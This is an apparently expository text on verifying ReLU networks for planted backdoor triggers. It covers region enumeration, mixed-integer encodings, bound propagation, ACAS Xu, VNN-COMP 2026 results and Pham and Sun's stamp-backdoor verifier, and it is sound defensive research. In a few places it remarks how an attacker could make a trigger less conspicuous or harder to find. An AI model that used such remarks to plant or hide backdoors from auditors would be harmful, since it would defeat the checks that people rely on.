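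Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, describes a version that keeps a separate list of pieces for each neuron, with the neuron's affine function on each piece. To compute a neuron in the next layer, the algorithm intersects pieces from different neurons, sums their functions using the new neuron's weights, adds its bias, and cuts each intersection where the total is zero. Linear programs remove empty intersections and redundant inequalities. Trying every combination at once would take too long, so the algorithm intersects the lists of two neurons, then intersects the result with the third neuron's list, and so on. Finally, it joins adjacent pieces that have the same affine function.

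Wang ran this on networks with seven inputs and ten neurons, testing 5,000 random networks for each of seven ways to arrange the neurons in layers. Shallower networks tended to have more linear regions. The deepest ones, such as those with five layers of two neurons, often had a constant output and therefore only one linear region for an auditor to check.

Xu and colleagues criticize subdivision because it has to pass the whole input range through the network before analysis can begin. With traversal, an auditor can check each region as soon as it is found and stop at any time. A subdivision program could get much the same benefit by following one piece of the input range through all the layers before returning to the others.

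Several newer tools produce more detailed lists or handle other cases. According to Stargalla and colleagues, *AffineLens* (2026) computes all linear regions in a bounded range of inputs. Masden's 2025 algorithm lists the complete structure of the activation regions, including how they fit together. A 2026 algorithm by Lezeau and colleagues returns merged linear regions as explicit unions of polyhedra.

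### Counting patterns with a mixed-integer solver

Serra and colleagues turned region counting into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. It also gets an output h and a second variable g, which is the output of an imaginary neuron that is on when the real one is off. The constraints are

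z = h − g

0 ≤ h ≤ H × a

0 ≤ g ≤ G × (1 − a)

where H and G are constants at least as large as h and g can become. If a is 1, then g is 0 and h equals z, so z cannot be negative. If a is 0, then h is 0 and z cannot be positive. The constraints for all the neurons together therefore have a solution only if some input produces the chosen states.

When z is exactly zero, both values of a satisfy the constraints, so the program might count a pattern that doesn't occur. To prevent this, Serra and colleagues have the solver maximize the smallest output among the neurons that are on, and count only solutions in which that output is positive.

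The solver can rule out many patterns at once. It fixes some of the a variables, lets the others take fractional values, and solves the resulting linear program. If that program has no solution, every pattern with those fixed values is ruled out. A solver normally stops at the best solution, but Serra and colleagues make it continue through the same search tree and collect all the others. The method lists every activation pattern within a given range of inputs, which must be bounded so that H and G exist.

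The MNIST networks had 784 inputs and 22 hidden neurons split between two layers. On a machine with 40 processors, the median time to count the regions was half a second with one neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second, about nine hours with 11 in each, and nearly three days with 19 in the first and three in the second. So the time per region is not fixed.

An auditor who needs only a rough count of regions can get one much faster. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2020) adds random parity constraints to the MILP. Each constraint fixes whether an even or odd number of a few chosen neurons are on, which removes about half of the remaining patterns. With 1,000 patterns, about one should be left after ten constraints, so the number of constraints needed to remove every pattern indicates how many there were.

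A single run could be lucky, so the algorithm repeats the process. Suppose that a share s of i runs still has a solution after j + 1 constraints, where s is more than one half, and let δ = s − 1/2. The probability that the network has more than 2^j regions is then at least

1 − (e^(2δ) / (1 + 2δ)^(1 + 2δ))^(i/2)

If every run still has a solution, 28 runs are enough for a probability above 99.5%. Constraints with two neurons are the fastest to handle, but those with five give better estimates. The method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions, though exact counting can be faster on networks with fewer than about 4,000.

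Serra and Ramalingam also lowered the upper bound by looking for stable neurons, which have the same state for every input in the range and so create no boundaries between regions. This closed 98% of the gap between the earlier upper bound and the true count in a network with 21 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, but almost none of it when the two layers were of similar size. These estimates can help an auditor decide whether listing every region is feasible, but they don't produce any regions to check.

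Counting pieces along a line takes even less computation. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts the network's exact number of pieces along each of 200 random lines in every experiment. Lines also hit small regions more often than single test inputs do. In the two-input example, a random line across the square passes through the trigger triangle about 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a random point, so at least one of 200 lines would almost certainly cross it. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.5, however, the chance for each line drops to about 10⁻²³.

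### Checking a listed region

Once an auditor has a region's activation pattern, the matrix formula from the first section gives the region's affine map. A linear program then finds the highest output inside the region, subject to its inequalities and the input limits. A second finds the lowest output, if that matters. Each solution includes an input that produces the extreme value, so the auditor can run that input through the network to confirm the result.

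The table below shows this check for all eight regions of the corner-trigger network.

| Pattern | Output | Highest output | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | everywhere in the region |
| 1000 | x1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| 0100 | x2 − 0.5 | 0.1 | (0, 0.6) |
| 0010 | x1 + 2·x2 − 1.2 | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1010 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.7 | 1.3 | (1, 0.5) |
| 0110 | x1 + 3·x2 − 1.7 | 1.8 | (0.5, 1) |
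| 1110 | 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 2.2 | 2.6 | (0.9, 1) |
| 1111 | 102·x1 + 103·x2 − 192.2 | 12.8 | (1, 1) |

If outputs above 5 violate the specification, the last region fails and the auditor has the exact input that triggers the behavior. The other seven results prove that no bad output exists elsewhere in the square. Even without a specification, the slopes of 102 and 103 stand out because all the others are 3 or less. An attacker could make them less conspicuous by choosing a larger corner and a smaller factor.

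Checking a region's highest output takes little computation compared with the rest of the search. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, finding a region's neighbors takes about 64 linear programs, and the check takes one more.

Classifiers compute a score for each class and usually convert the scores to probabilities. Xu and colleagues propose finding the lowest probability of the correct class in each region. This requires maximizing a convex function, which can have many local maxima, so an ordinary convex solver might return the wrong one, although Xu and colleagues say that convexity guarantees the best answer. An auditor who only wants to know whether the label can change doesn't need the probability. For each wrong class, a linear program can maximize that class's score minus the correct class's score, and the label can change only if one of the results is at least zero.

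### How the regions connect

Gaines and Bi recorded every shared face during their searches, which gives a map of how the regions connect. They proved that the average region of a network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbors, regardless of the number of neurons or layers.

Their proof builds up the network one neuron at a time. Suppose that the network so far has R regions and F faces, and that F ≤ d × R. A new neuron in the last layer adds a boundary made of p flat pieces, and therefore p new regions. The pieces themselves are p new faces, and the boundary also splits q old faces in two, so there are p + q more faces in total. The new boundary is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, divided into p regions by q faces, so the same rule in one dimension fewer gives q ≤ (d − 1) × p. Therefore

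F + p + q ≤ d × R + p + (d − 1) × p = d × (R + p)

and the rule still holds. Since each face belongs to two regions, the average number of neighbors is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions, which is at most 2d.

If the first layer has at least d neurons, every region also has at least d neighbors. Gaines and Bi found that the average approaches the limit quickly as networks grow. The table shows their results for networks with four layers of 16 neurons. The last column shows their estimate of the number of crossings between the two regions that are farthest apart in each network.

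| Inputs | Regions | Average neighbors | Limit (2d) | Most crossings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 3.94 | 4 | 81 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 5.91 | 6 | 82 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 8 | 76 |
| 5 | 5.03 million | 9.80 | 10 | 71 |

With four inputs, a search solves one linear program for each of 64 neurons in every region and finds about eight faces on average, so about 56 of the 64 programs find no face. A faster way to pick out the likely faces could save most of that work.

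The number of crossings barely depends on the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi proved that any region can reach any other in at most (m + 1)^ℓ crossings, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. With one layer, a straight line between two points crosses each neuron's boundary at most once, so m crossings are enough. With two layers, the line passes through at most m + 1 of the first layer's regions. The second layer's boundaries are flat inside each of these regions, so the line crosses at most m of them per region. The total is at most m + (m + 1) × m, or (m + 1)² − 1. Each further layer multiplies the limit by m + 1. For four layers of 16 neurons, the limit is 83,521, about a thousand times the measured values.

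A trigger region can be hard to find even when the path to it is short, because the auditor doesn't know which faces to cross. In a network with 135 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, all 2^100 activation patterns normally occur. Any region can be reached from any other in at most 100 crossings, one for each neuron whose state differs. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger's pattern might have to try as many as 2^100 patterns to find it.

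The outputs along the way may not point toward the trigger either. The trigger neuron adds exactly zero until it turns on, so it doesn't affect the affine map in the region next door. In the corner example, the ordinary output rises toward the trigger, but the attacker could choose a corner where it doesn't. A search that works outward from the starting region has to go through all the regions fewer than k crossings away before it reaches one k crossings away.

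Gaines and Bi found the regions containing 10,000 training points in each of three networks, trained on California house prices, MNIST digits and CIFAR10, a set of small color images. These regions tended to have more than 2d neighbors, while the average over all regions is at most 2d. As they trained the digit network, its data points gradually came to lie in regions with more neighbors.

If an attacker poisons the training data, some training points lie in the trigger region, so it might also have unusually many neighbors. An auditor could try starting with regions that have many neighbors but contain no clean data. This is speculative, since Gaines and Bi did not study backdoored networks, and a trigger added by hand can look quite different. The corner trigger, for example, has only one neighbor inside the square.

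The MNIST and CIFAR10 experiments covered only the last few layers of each network, which take five inputs for MNIST and ten for CIFAR10. An auditor who does the same can list regions for part of a much larger network, but some of those regions may be unreachable from any image. The auditor would still have to find an image that produces the input that triggers the bad behavior in those layers.

### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

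For Gaines and Bi's networks with 64 neurons, going from two inputs to three multiplied the number of regions by about 26, going to four multiplied it by 11, and going to five by eight. This is close to the growth given by the approximation N^d/d! for N neurons and d inputs, since adding an input multiplies that expression by N and divides it by the new number of inputs. Each region also needs about N linear programs, so the total number of linear programs is roughly N^(d+1)/d!. For the networks with five inputs, that comes to about 320 million.

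The largest searches took up to 12 hours on 32 processors. If that was the time for five million regions, the same computer could list about 120 regions per second. The one-layer formula was fairly accurate for these networks. For 64 neurons and ten inputs, it predicts 180 billion regions, which would take about 50 years to list. A thousand times as many processors could finish in under three weeks. With 20 inputs, there would be about 3 × 10^16 regions, and the original computer would need about nine million years. Larger linear programs take longer to solve, so these estimates are probably too low.

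The number of neurons also limits the total. A network with 20 hidden neurons has at most 2^20 patterns, or about a million, however many inputs it has. At the same rate, a search could list them all in less than three hours, although hundreds of inputs would make each linear program slower.

Listing every region can be impractical even for ordinary small networks. The house-price network has only eight inputs and one layer of 128 neurons, but the one-layer formula gives it about 1.5 trillion regions. Gaines and Bi stopped that search after eight million regions, or about one in 190,000. They stopped the search of the CIFAR10 layers at the same number. A partial search can find a bad output, but it can't prove that none exists.

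## Searching for a bad region with mixed-integer programming

An auditor who only wants to know whether a bad output exists can use a solver to search for the input with the highest output, without listing every region. The solver chooses each neuron's on or off state along with the input, so it can discard large groups of regions at once. Such a solver can be a complete verifier, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the specification or returns an input that violates it.

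### Encoding a neuron

Suppose that a neuron's z stays between l and u for all the inputs considered, with l below zero and u above it. Let y be the neuron's output, and let a be a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities then describe the neuron:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u × a

y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves that these inequalities are equivalent to y = max(0, z). If a is 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the fourth makes y equal to z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases the remaining inequality holds because l ≤ z ≤ u.

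This is the region-counting program of Serra and colleagues with one variable eliminated. Substituting g = h − z into their constraints, with H = u and G = −l, gives the same four inequalities. As in their program, each full assignment of zeros and ones is an activation pattern. When z is exactly zero, the binary variable can be either 0 or 1, which doesn't matter here because the output is the same.

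In the corner-trigger network, the trigger neuron has z = x1 + x2 − 1.9. Both inputs are between 0 and 1, so l = −1.9 and u = 0.1, and the inequalities become

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x1 + x2 − 1.9

y ≤ 0.1 × a

y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.9 × a

The three ordinary neurons are encoded the same way, with z between −0.5 and 0.5 for the first two and between −1.2 and 1.8 for the third. The MILP maximizes the sum of the three ordinary outputs plus 100 times the trigger neuron's output. The maximum is 12.8, at the corner (1, 1), where all four neurons are on.

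### Relaxing the problem

To find that solution, the solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program. This relaxed problem allows every solution the original does, and some others, so its maximum is at least as high. If the relaxed maximum is too low to count as bad, no region contains a bad output.

For any given z, the highest y that the relaxed inequalities allow is

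u × (z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of y against z, this line and the lines y = 0 and y = z enclose a triangle. The real neuron's output always lies on the two lower sides, while the relaxed neuron's output can lie anywhere in the triangle. For the trigger neuron, the upper side is 0.05 × (x1 + x2). At (0.5, 0.5), the real trigger adds nothing to the network's output, but the relaxed one can add up to 5. At (1, 1), both add 10.

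The upper sides for the ordinary neurons are 0.5·x1, 0.5·x2 and 0.6·x1 + 1.2·x2. Adding everything up, the relaxed output is at most

6.1·x1 + 6.7·x2

which is highest at (1, 1), where it equals 12.8. Reaching that value requires every a to be exactly 1, so the relaxed solution is also a solution to the original problem. The solver is finished after one linear program.

The version with 20 inputs is just as easy. The trigger neuron's z ranges from −19.5 to 0.5, and the upper side of its triangle is 0.025 times the sum of the inputs. This upper bound is highest when every input is 1, so one linear program finds that corner unless the rest of the network moves the relaxed maximum elsewhere. Random testing would practically never hit the same corner. However, this trigger is in the first layer and its weights point at the corner, and a trigger deeper in a network can be much harder to find.

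### Ruling out many regions at once

Proving that no bad output exists often takes more than one step. Suppose outputs above 5 are bad and the auditor checks only inputs with x1 ≤ 0.8, where the trigger never turns on. If the solver keeps the old values of l and u, the relaxed maximum is 6.1 × 0.8 + 6.7 = 11.58. Since this is above 5, it doesn't rule out a bad output, but the network's true maximum may be lower.

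The solver therefore splits the problem in two according to the state of the trigger neuron. If the neuron is on, x1 + x2 must be at least 1.9, which is impossible because the sum is at most 1.8. If it is off, the remaining neurons have a relaxed maximum of 1.1 × 0.8 + 1.7 = 2.58. That is below 5, so the proof is complete. This single bound rules out all seven ordinary regions, each of which extends into this part of the square.

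This method is branch and bound. The general procedure is:

1. Compute a relaxed bound for the current set of inputs.
2. If the bound rules out a bad output, discard the whole set.
3. If the relaxed solution is a real bad input, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, choose a neuron whose state is still open, and split the set into inputs that turn it on and inputs that turn it off.
5. Repeat for each part until none is left.

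When the solver discards a set in which k neurons are not yet fixed, it rules out up to 2^k activation patterns at once. At worst, it has to keep splitting until every neuron is fixed. Each remaining set is then a single activation region, on which the bound is exact, and the search becomes a slow way to list regions. The problem is NP-hard, so no solver is likely to avoid such cases altogether.

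### Tightening the bounds

The split in the last example was unnecessary. With x1 ≤ 0.8, the trigger neuron's z is at most −0.1, so recalculating the bounds shows before any split that the neuron is always off. This makes it stable, and the solver can replace its output with zero. If a neuron is always on, the solver can replace it with y = z. Only unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs and off for others, need a binary variable.

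Interval arithmetic finds l and u with the least computation, by adding up the lowest and highest possible values of each term. Its bounds are exact in the first layer if the inputs vary independently, but can be too loose in later layers. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two first-layer neurons, max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x). Each can reach 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives their sum a maximum of 1. If a second-layer neuron has z equal to that sum minus 0.7, its upper bound is 0.3 and it seems unstable. But the two first-layer neurons are never both on. A linear program that uses their triangles limits them to 0.5·x and 0.5·(1 − x), so their sum is at most 0.5, which means the second-layer neuron's z is at most −0.2 and the neuron is always off. If the network multiplied this neuron's output by 100, the looser bound would make it look like a possible trigger that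 could add 30 to the output, and the solver would have to split the problem to rule it out.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, applies interval arithmetic first and uses linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. They tested it on networks that classify MNIST digits, searching for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that would produce a wrong label. The table shows averages per image.

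| Network and training method | Hidden neurons | Unstable neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
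| One layer of 500, trained with semidefinite-programming bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 neurons took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. It also depends on how many labels have not been ruled out, and MIPVerify could not rule out any wrong label in advance for the 500-neuron network.

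For the first network in the table, 121 unstable neurons allow more than 10^36 combinations of states, but MIPVerify explored fewer than two nodes of the search tree per image on average, and none for at least half of the images. It found a harmful change for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. A strong gradient-based attack, which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the error, found harmful changes for only 4.11%. Even with access to the network's weights, the attack missed about one vulnerable image in 16, and it missed one in five in a version of the network trained and tested for changes of up to 0.4.

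### Propagating bounds on a GPU

Linear programs are accurate but slow, and they don't run well on graphics processors (GPUs). Most leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation instead. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on CROWN, an earlier method that replaces each unstable neuron's triangle with one line above and one line below. CROWN then works backward from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer, until it has an affine function of the inputs that bounds the network's output.

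In the corner-trigger network, this function is 6.1·x1 + 6.7·x2, the same as before. Its maximum over a box can be found without a solver by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its highest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its lowest. The lower line can be y = α × z for any α between 0 and 1. Every such α gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust α by gradient ascent to get a better one.

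CROWN alone cannot take full advantage of a split. Suppose that the solver has fixed the trigger neuron as off, over the whole square. The remaining bound is 1.1·x1 + 1.7·x2, which is 2.8 at (1, 1), although that corner would turn the trigger on. Wang and colleagues add a multiple β of the split's own inequality. Since 1.9 − x1 − x2 cannot be negative when the trigger is off, the output is still at most

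1.1·x1 + 1.7·x2 + β × (1.9 − x1 − x2)

for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1.1, the x1 terms cancel and leave 0.6·x2 + 2.09, whose maximum is 2.69. A linear program gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues prove that this match is general: with the best α and β, and the same l and u, their bound equals the linear program's. If a branch is impossible, the bound can fall without limit as β grows, so the program can detect that and discard the branch.

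In a comparison on 100 tasks for a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per task, an older branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programs took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the tasks. The newer verifier took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3%, even though it explored about 200 times as many branches. For this network, computing many quick bounds worked better than computing a few slow ones.

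Some small networks remained difficult. On an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, Wang and colleagues' method proved 69.9% of 1,000 images safe. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% could be safe, so 14.3% were undecided.

### Collision avoidance: a failure in a small control network

The best-known test of complete verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. The system's developers also built a prototype with 45 ReLU networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other factors, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. Six layers of 50 neurons produce scores for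 five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties that these networks should have. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It lets a neuron's output differ temporarily from max(0, z), then repairs the mismatch, and it splits on a neuron only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed the states of all the others.

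One property concerned a network that handles a large vertical separation after previous advice to turn weakly left. The network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, after 40,102 seconds (about 11 hours) and 116,697 splits. The lookup table gave different advice for that input, so the network had failed to reproduce the system it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

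Listing regions would have been much slower. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the one-layer formula gives about 20 billion regions over the whole input space. At the 120 regions per second estimated in the previous section, listing them would take more than five years. If there are many bad inputs, a region-by-region search can still find one early. Using their traversal on the ACAS Xu networks, Xu and colleagues identified the violating networks after one region for two of the properties they tested. For property 2, they identified most of the violating networks after 10,000 regions.

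Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the developers decided the behavior was acceptable, so the specification was stricter than it needed to be. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant.

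An auditor also learns little from a single violating input about how common the problem is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimated that one of the networks had at least 23,547 inputs that violate property 2, counting only inputs rounded to three decimal places. The auditor can compute the bad input's activation pattern, check how much of the corresponding region is bad, then exclude that pattern and search again. Repeating this until the search finds no more bad inputs lists every bad region without listing the harmless ones.

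### What verifiers could solve in 2026

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Reluplex timed out on five cases, including one with a large range of inputs, but in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, three programs each solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved that the property held in 139 tasks and found violations in the other 47.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines Wang and colleagues' method with later improvements and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks,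 or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 92%.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks. Some time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier checks | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight situations | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve (control) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within fixed limits | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
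| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around rewordings of a sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
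| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one, some or all pixels | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The overall share depends heavily on which tasks the organizers included. SafeNLP supplies almost a third of them, and without it α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. Some benchmarks also leave out easy cases or use especially hard ones. One has 60 tasks drawn from a set of 60,000 on image classifiers trained to resist small changes. α,β-CROWN had previously timed out on only 5% of the full set, but the 60 included 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition it solved 38 of the 60.

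SoundnessBench is the benchmark closest to a search for hidden behavior. It contains deliberately planted bad inputs that standard gradient attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found bad inputs in 45 of the 60 tasks, and Vibecheck found them in 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting, found none. This is good evidence that verifiers can expose planted behavior that attacks miss. However, each task specified which inputs to search and which outputs counted as bad, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have that information.

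Verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organizers can confirm a bad input by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No other program found a bad input for any of these tasks. But the benchmark's creators had filtered out nearly all tasks with known bad inputs, so it would probably not reveal false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. An auditor could also run several independent verifiers and compare their answers.

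### From small boxes to the whole input domain

Most of the image results concern small boxes around known inputs, where bounds are tight. Widening the box widens the bounds. Suppose a first-layer neuron's z is 1 at the center of the box and the absolute values of its weights add up to 8. If each input can move by up to 0.1, z can move by up to 0.8, so it stays between 0.2 and 1.8 and the neuron is stable. If each input can move by up to 0.5, z ranges from −3 to 5 and the neuron is unstable. This wider range then widens the bounds of neurons in the next layer that might otherwise have been stable.

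Katz and colleagues measured the effect on one ACAS Xu network. They chose an input point and used Reluplex to check whether the network's advice stayed the same when each of the point's five coordinates changed by up to a fixed amount.

| Largest change to each input | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |

Making the box ten times as wide made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that small changes to the input have only small effects on the output anywhere in the input domain. This doubled the number of neurons, because it required one copy of the network for the original input and another for the changed input. They succeeded only with small networks.

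Loose bounds slow the search even if the box stays small. In one experiment, Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u over all possible images but searched only within 0.1 of each test image. The average number of nodes explored rose from 1.9 to 650, and the time for the main search from 0.08 to 56 seconds. A search over all possible images would have to use those loose bounds and cover a far larger set of inputs.

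The number of inputs doesn't determine the difficulty by itself. The 2026 competition included synthetic networks with up to 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, that encode logic puzzles. A bad output exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Four programs solved all 100 tasks over the entire domain. The 50 puzzles with solutions were fairly easy, since SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and mainly samples inputs, solved 49 of them. The programs differed much more in proving that the other 50 had no solution, and several proved none. These networks have a single hidden layer and a very regular structure, so trained networks of the same size could be harder or easier.

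Small boxes around known inputs can miss a trigger for the same reason that local region counts can. In the two-input example, a verifier could correctly prove that no output exceeds 5 when each input is within 0.1 of (0.75, 0.75), even though the network has a trigger outside that box. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the altered image can fall outside a box that allows only small changes to each pixel.

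The auditor could instead cover the whole domain with small boxes. If each box is 0.2 wide, five inputs between 0 and 1 require 3,125 boxes, but 20 inputs require about 95 trillion. Some verifiers use fewer boxes by starting with one large box and dividing it only where the bound is too loose. Ladner and colleagues describe several programs that split the inputs this way, including PyRAT, which does so mainly for smaller networks. With many inputs, halving one input's range barely tightens the bounds, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

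## Verifying that no trigger exists

"This network has no backdoor" is harder to define precisely than "small changes to this image cannot alter its label." To prove the second claim, a verifier only has to search a small box of inputs around the image. But a backdoor is useful to an attacker because the same trigger works on many inputs, so a single misclassified input does not show that such a trigger exists. To rule out a backdoor, a verifier has to check every possible trigger and determine how many inputs each one affects.

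### One stamp for many inputs

The simplest trigger is a stamp, a patch of fixed pixel values that replaces the same part of every image. For a given target label, a network has a backdoor of this kind if

there is a stamp such that nearly all stamped inputs get the target label

and it has none if

for every stamp, more than a few stamped inputs get some other label.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines the strictest version, in which the stamp must work on every allowed input. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) defines a less strict one for perturbations, which add to the pixels instead of replacing them. It measures the largest share of inputs whose labels a single, sufficiently small perturbation can change.

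The corner-trigger network shows how a backdoor differs from a bad output. Suppose that outputs above 5 are bad and the attacker can stamp only one of the two inputs. With x1 fixed at 1, the output exceeds 5 only if x2 is above about 0.924, which is 7.6% of its range. Stamping x2 instead works equally rarely. A verifier looking for one-input stamps that work at least 80% of the time would correctly find none, although the output at (1, 1) is 12.8. A stamp on both inputs works every time but replaces the entire input, so a backdoor specification has to limit the size of the stamp.

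### Checking a few images at once

Early guarantees against backdoors applied to training, so they don't help an auditor who receives a finished network. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as one function, and adds random noise to the training data and the test example to mask the trigger. *RAB* (2020) also certifies a training process.

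Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, presented the first verifier that tries to prove a finished network free of backdoors. The auditor chooses the stamp's height and width, a target label and a success rate θ. The core of the method takes K images and looks for a stamp that gives all of them the target label:

1. Choose a position for the stamp.
2. For each image, keep the pixels outside the stamp as they are, and let each pixel inside it take any value from 0 to 1.
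3. Compute linear constraints that every successful stamp must satisfy, including that the target label's score is higher than all the others.
4. Combine the constraints for all K images, using the same variables for the stamp's pixels in each.
5. If the combined constraints have no solution, no stamp at this position works on all K images. Repeat from step 1 with the next position.

Step 3 uses abstract interpretation, which analyzes a program by following sets of possible values instead of single ones. Pham and Sun use DeepPoly, an existing method that, like CROWN, bounds each neuron's output between linear functions. A 3 × 3 stamp has 676 possible positions on an MNIST image, but at each position only nine of the 784 inputs vary, so the bounds can stay fairly tight even though those nine pixels can change completely. If the bounds show that no stamp at a position can give one particular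 image the target label, the verifier rules out that position without checking the remaining images.

The constraints also allow some outputs that the network cannot produce, so a stamp that satisfies them might not work. The verifier therefore tests the stamp on the actual network. If it fails, an optimizer adjusts it to reduce the total loss over the images that do not yet get the target label. Each such image's loss is the gap between the highest other score and the target's score, plus a tiny constant. The optimizer succeeds if the total reaches zero.

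For a set of images, the method can prove that no stamp works on all of them, find a stamp that does, or return no answer. It is not a complete verifier because it can return no answer.

### From a few images to a success rate

Real backdoors rarely work on every image, so Pham and Sun combine many small checks into a statement about the success rate. If some stamp had a success rate of at least θ, it would work on all K randomly chosen images with probability at least θ^K. The chance that no stamp works on all of them would then be at most

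1 − θ^K

For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. If the verifier can prove considerably more than 41% of random five-image sets safe, no stamp reaches a success rate of 90%.

A sequential test determines when the evidence is strong enough. With a margin of 0.01 on each side, it compares the hypothesis that about 42% of sets are safe with the hypothesis that about 40% are. It tracks the likelihood of the results so far under the 40% hypothesis, divided by their likelihood under the 42% hypothesis. Each set that the verifier proves safe multiplies this ratio by about 0.952, and each other set multiplies it by about 1.034. For error rates of 1%, the test accepts the network as safe once the ratio is at most 0.01/0.99. If the ratio reaches 99 first, the test ends without a conclusion, since many sets could be unproved simply because the bounds were loose.

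Pham and Sun's example is a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. For target label 0, the test took 95 rounds, the fewest that can bring the ratio down far enough, so the verifier must have proved all 95 sets safe. Label 2 took 188 rounds, which corresponds to 133 safe sets and 55 others, or 71% safe, still well above the threshold.

The choice of K is a compromise. A single image is often easy to fool with a few pixels, so with K = 1 the verifier would rarely prove anything. A larger K makes it harder for one stamp to work on the whole set, but the test needs more rounds and more images in each round. The table shows the fewest rounds possible with the same margin and error rates.

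| Success rate θ | Images per set K | 1 − θ^K | Fewest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.41 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.65 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.67 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.89 | 206 |

Even a successful test leaves a small chance of error. Its result also applies only to images like those it samples, which in Pham and Sun's experiments were the 10,000 MNIST test images.

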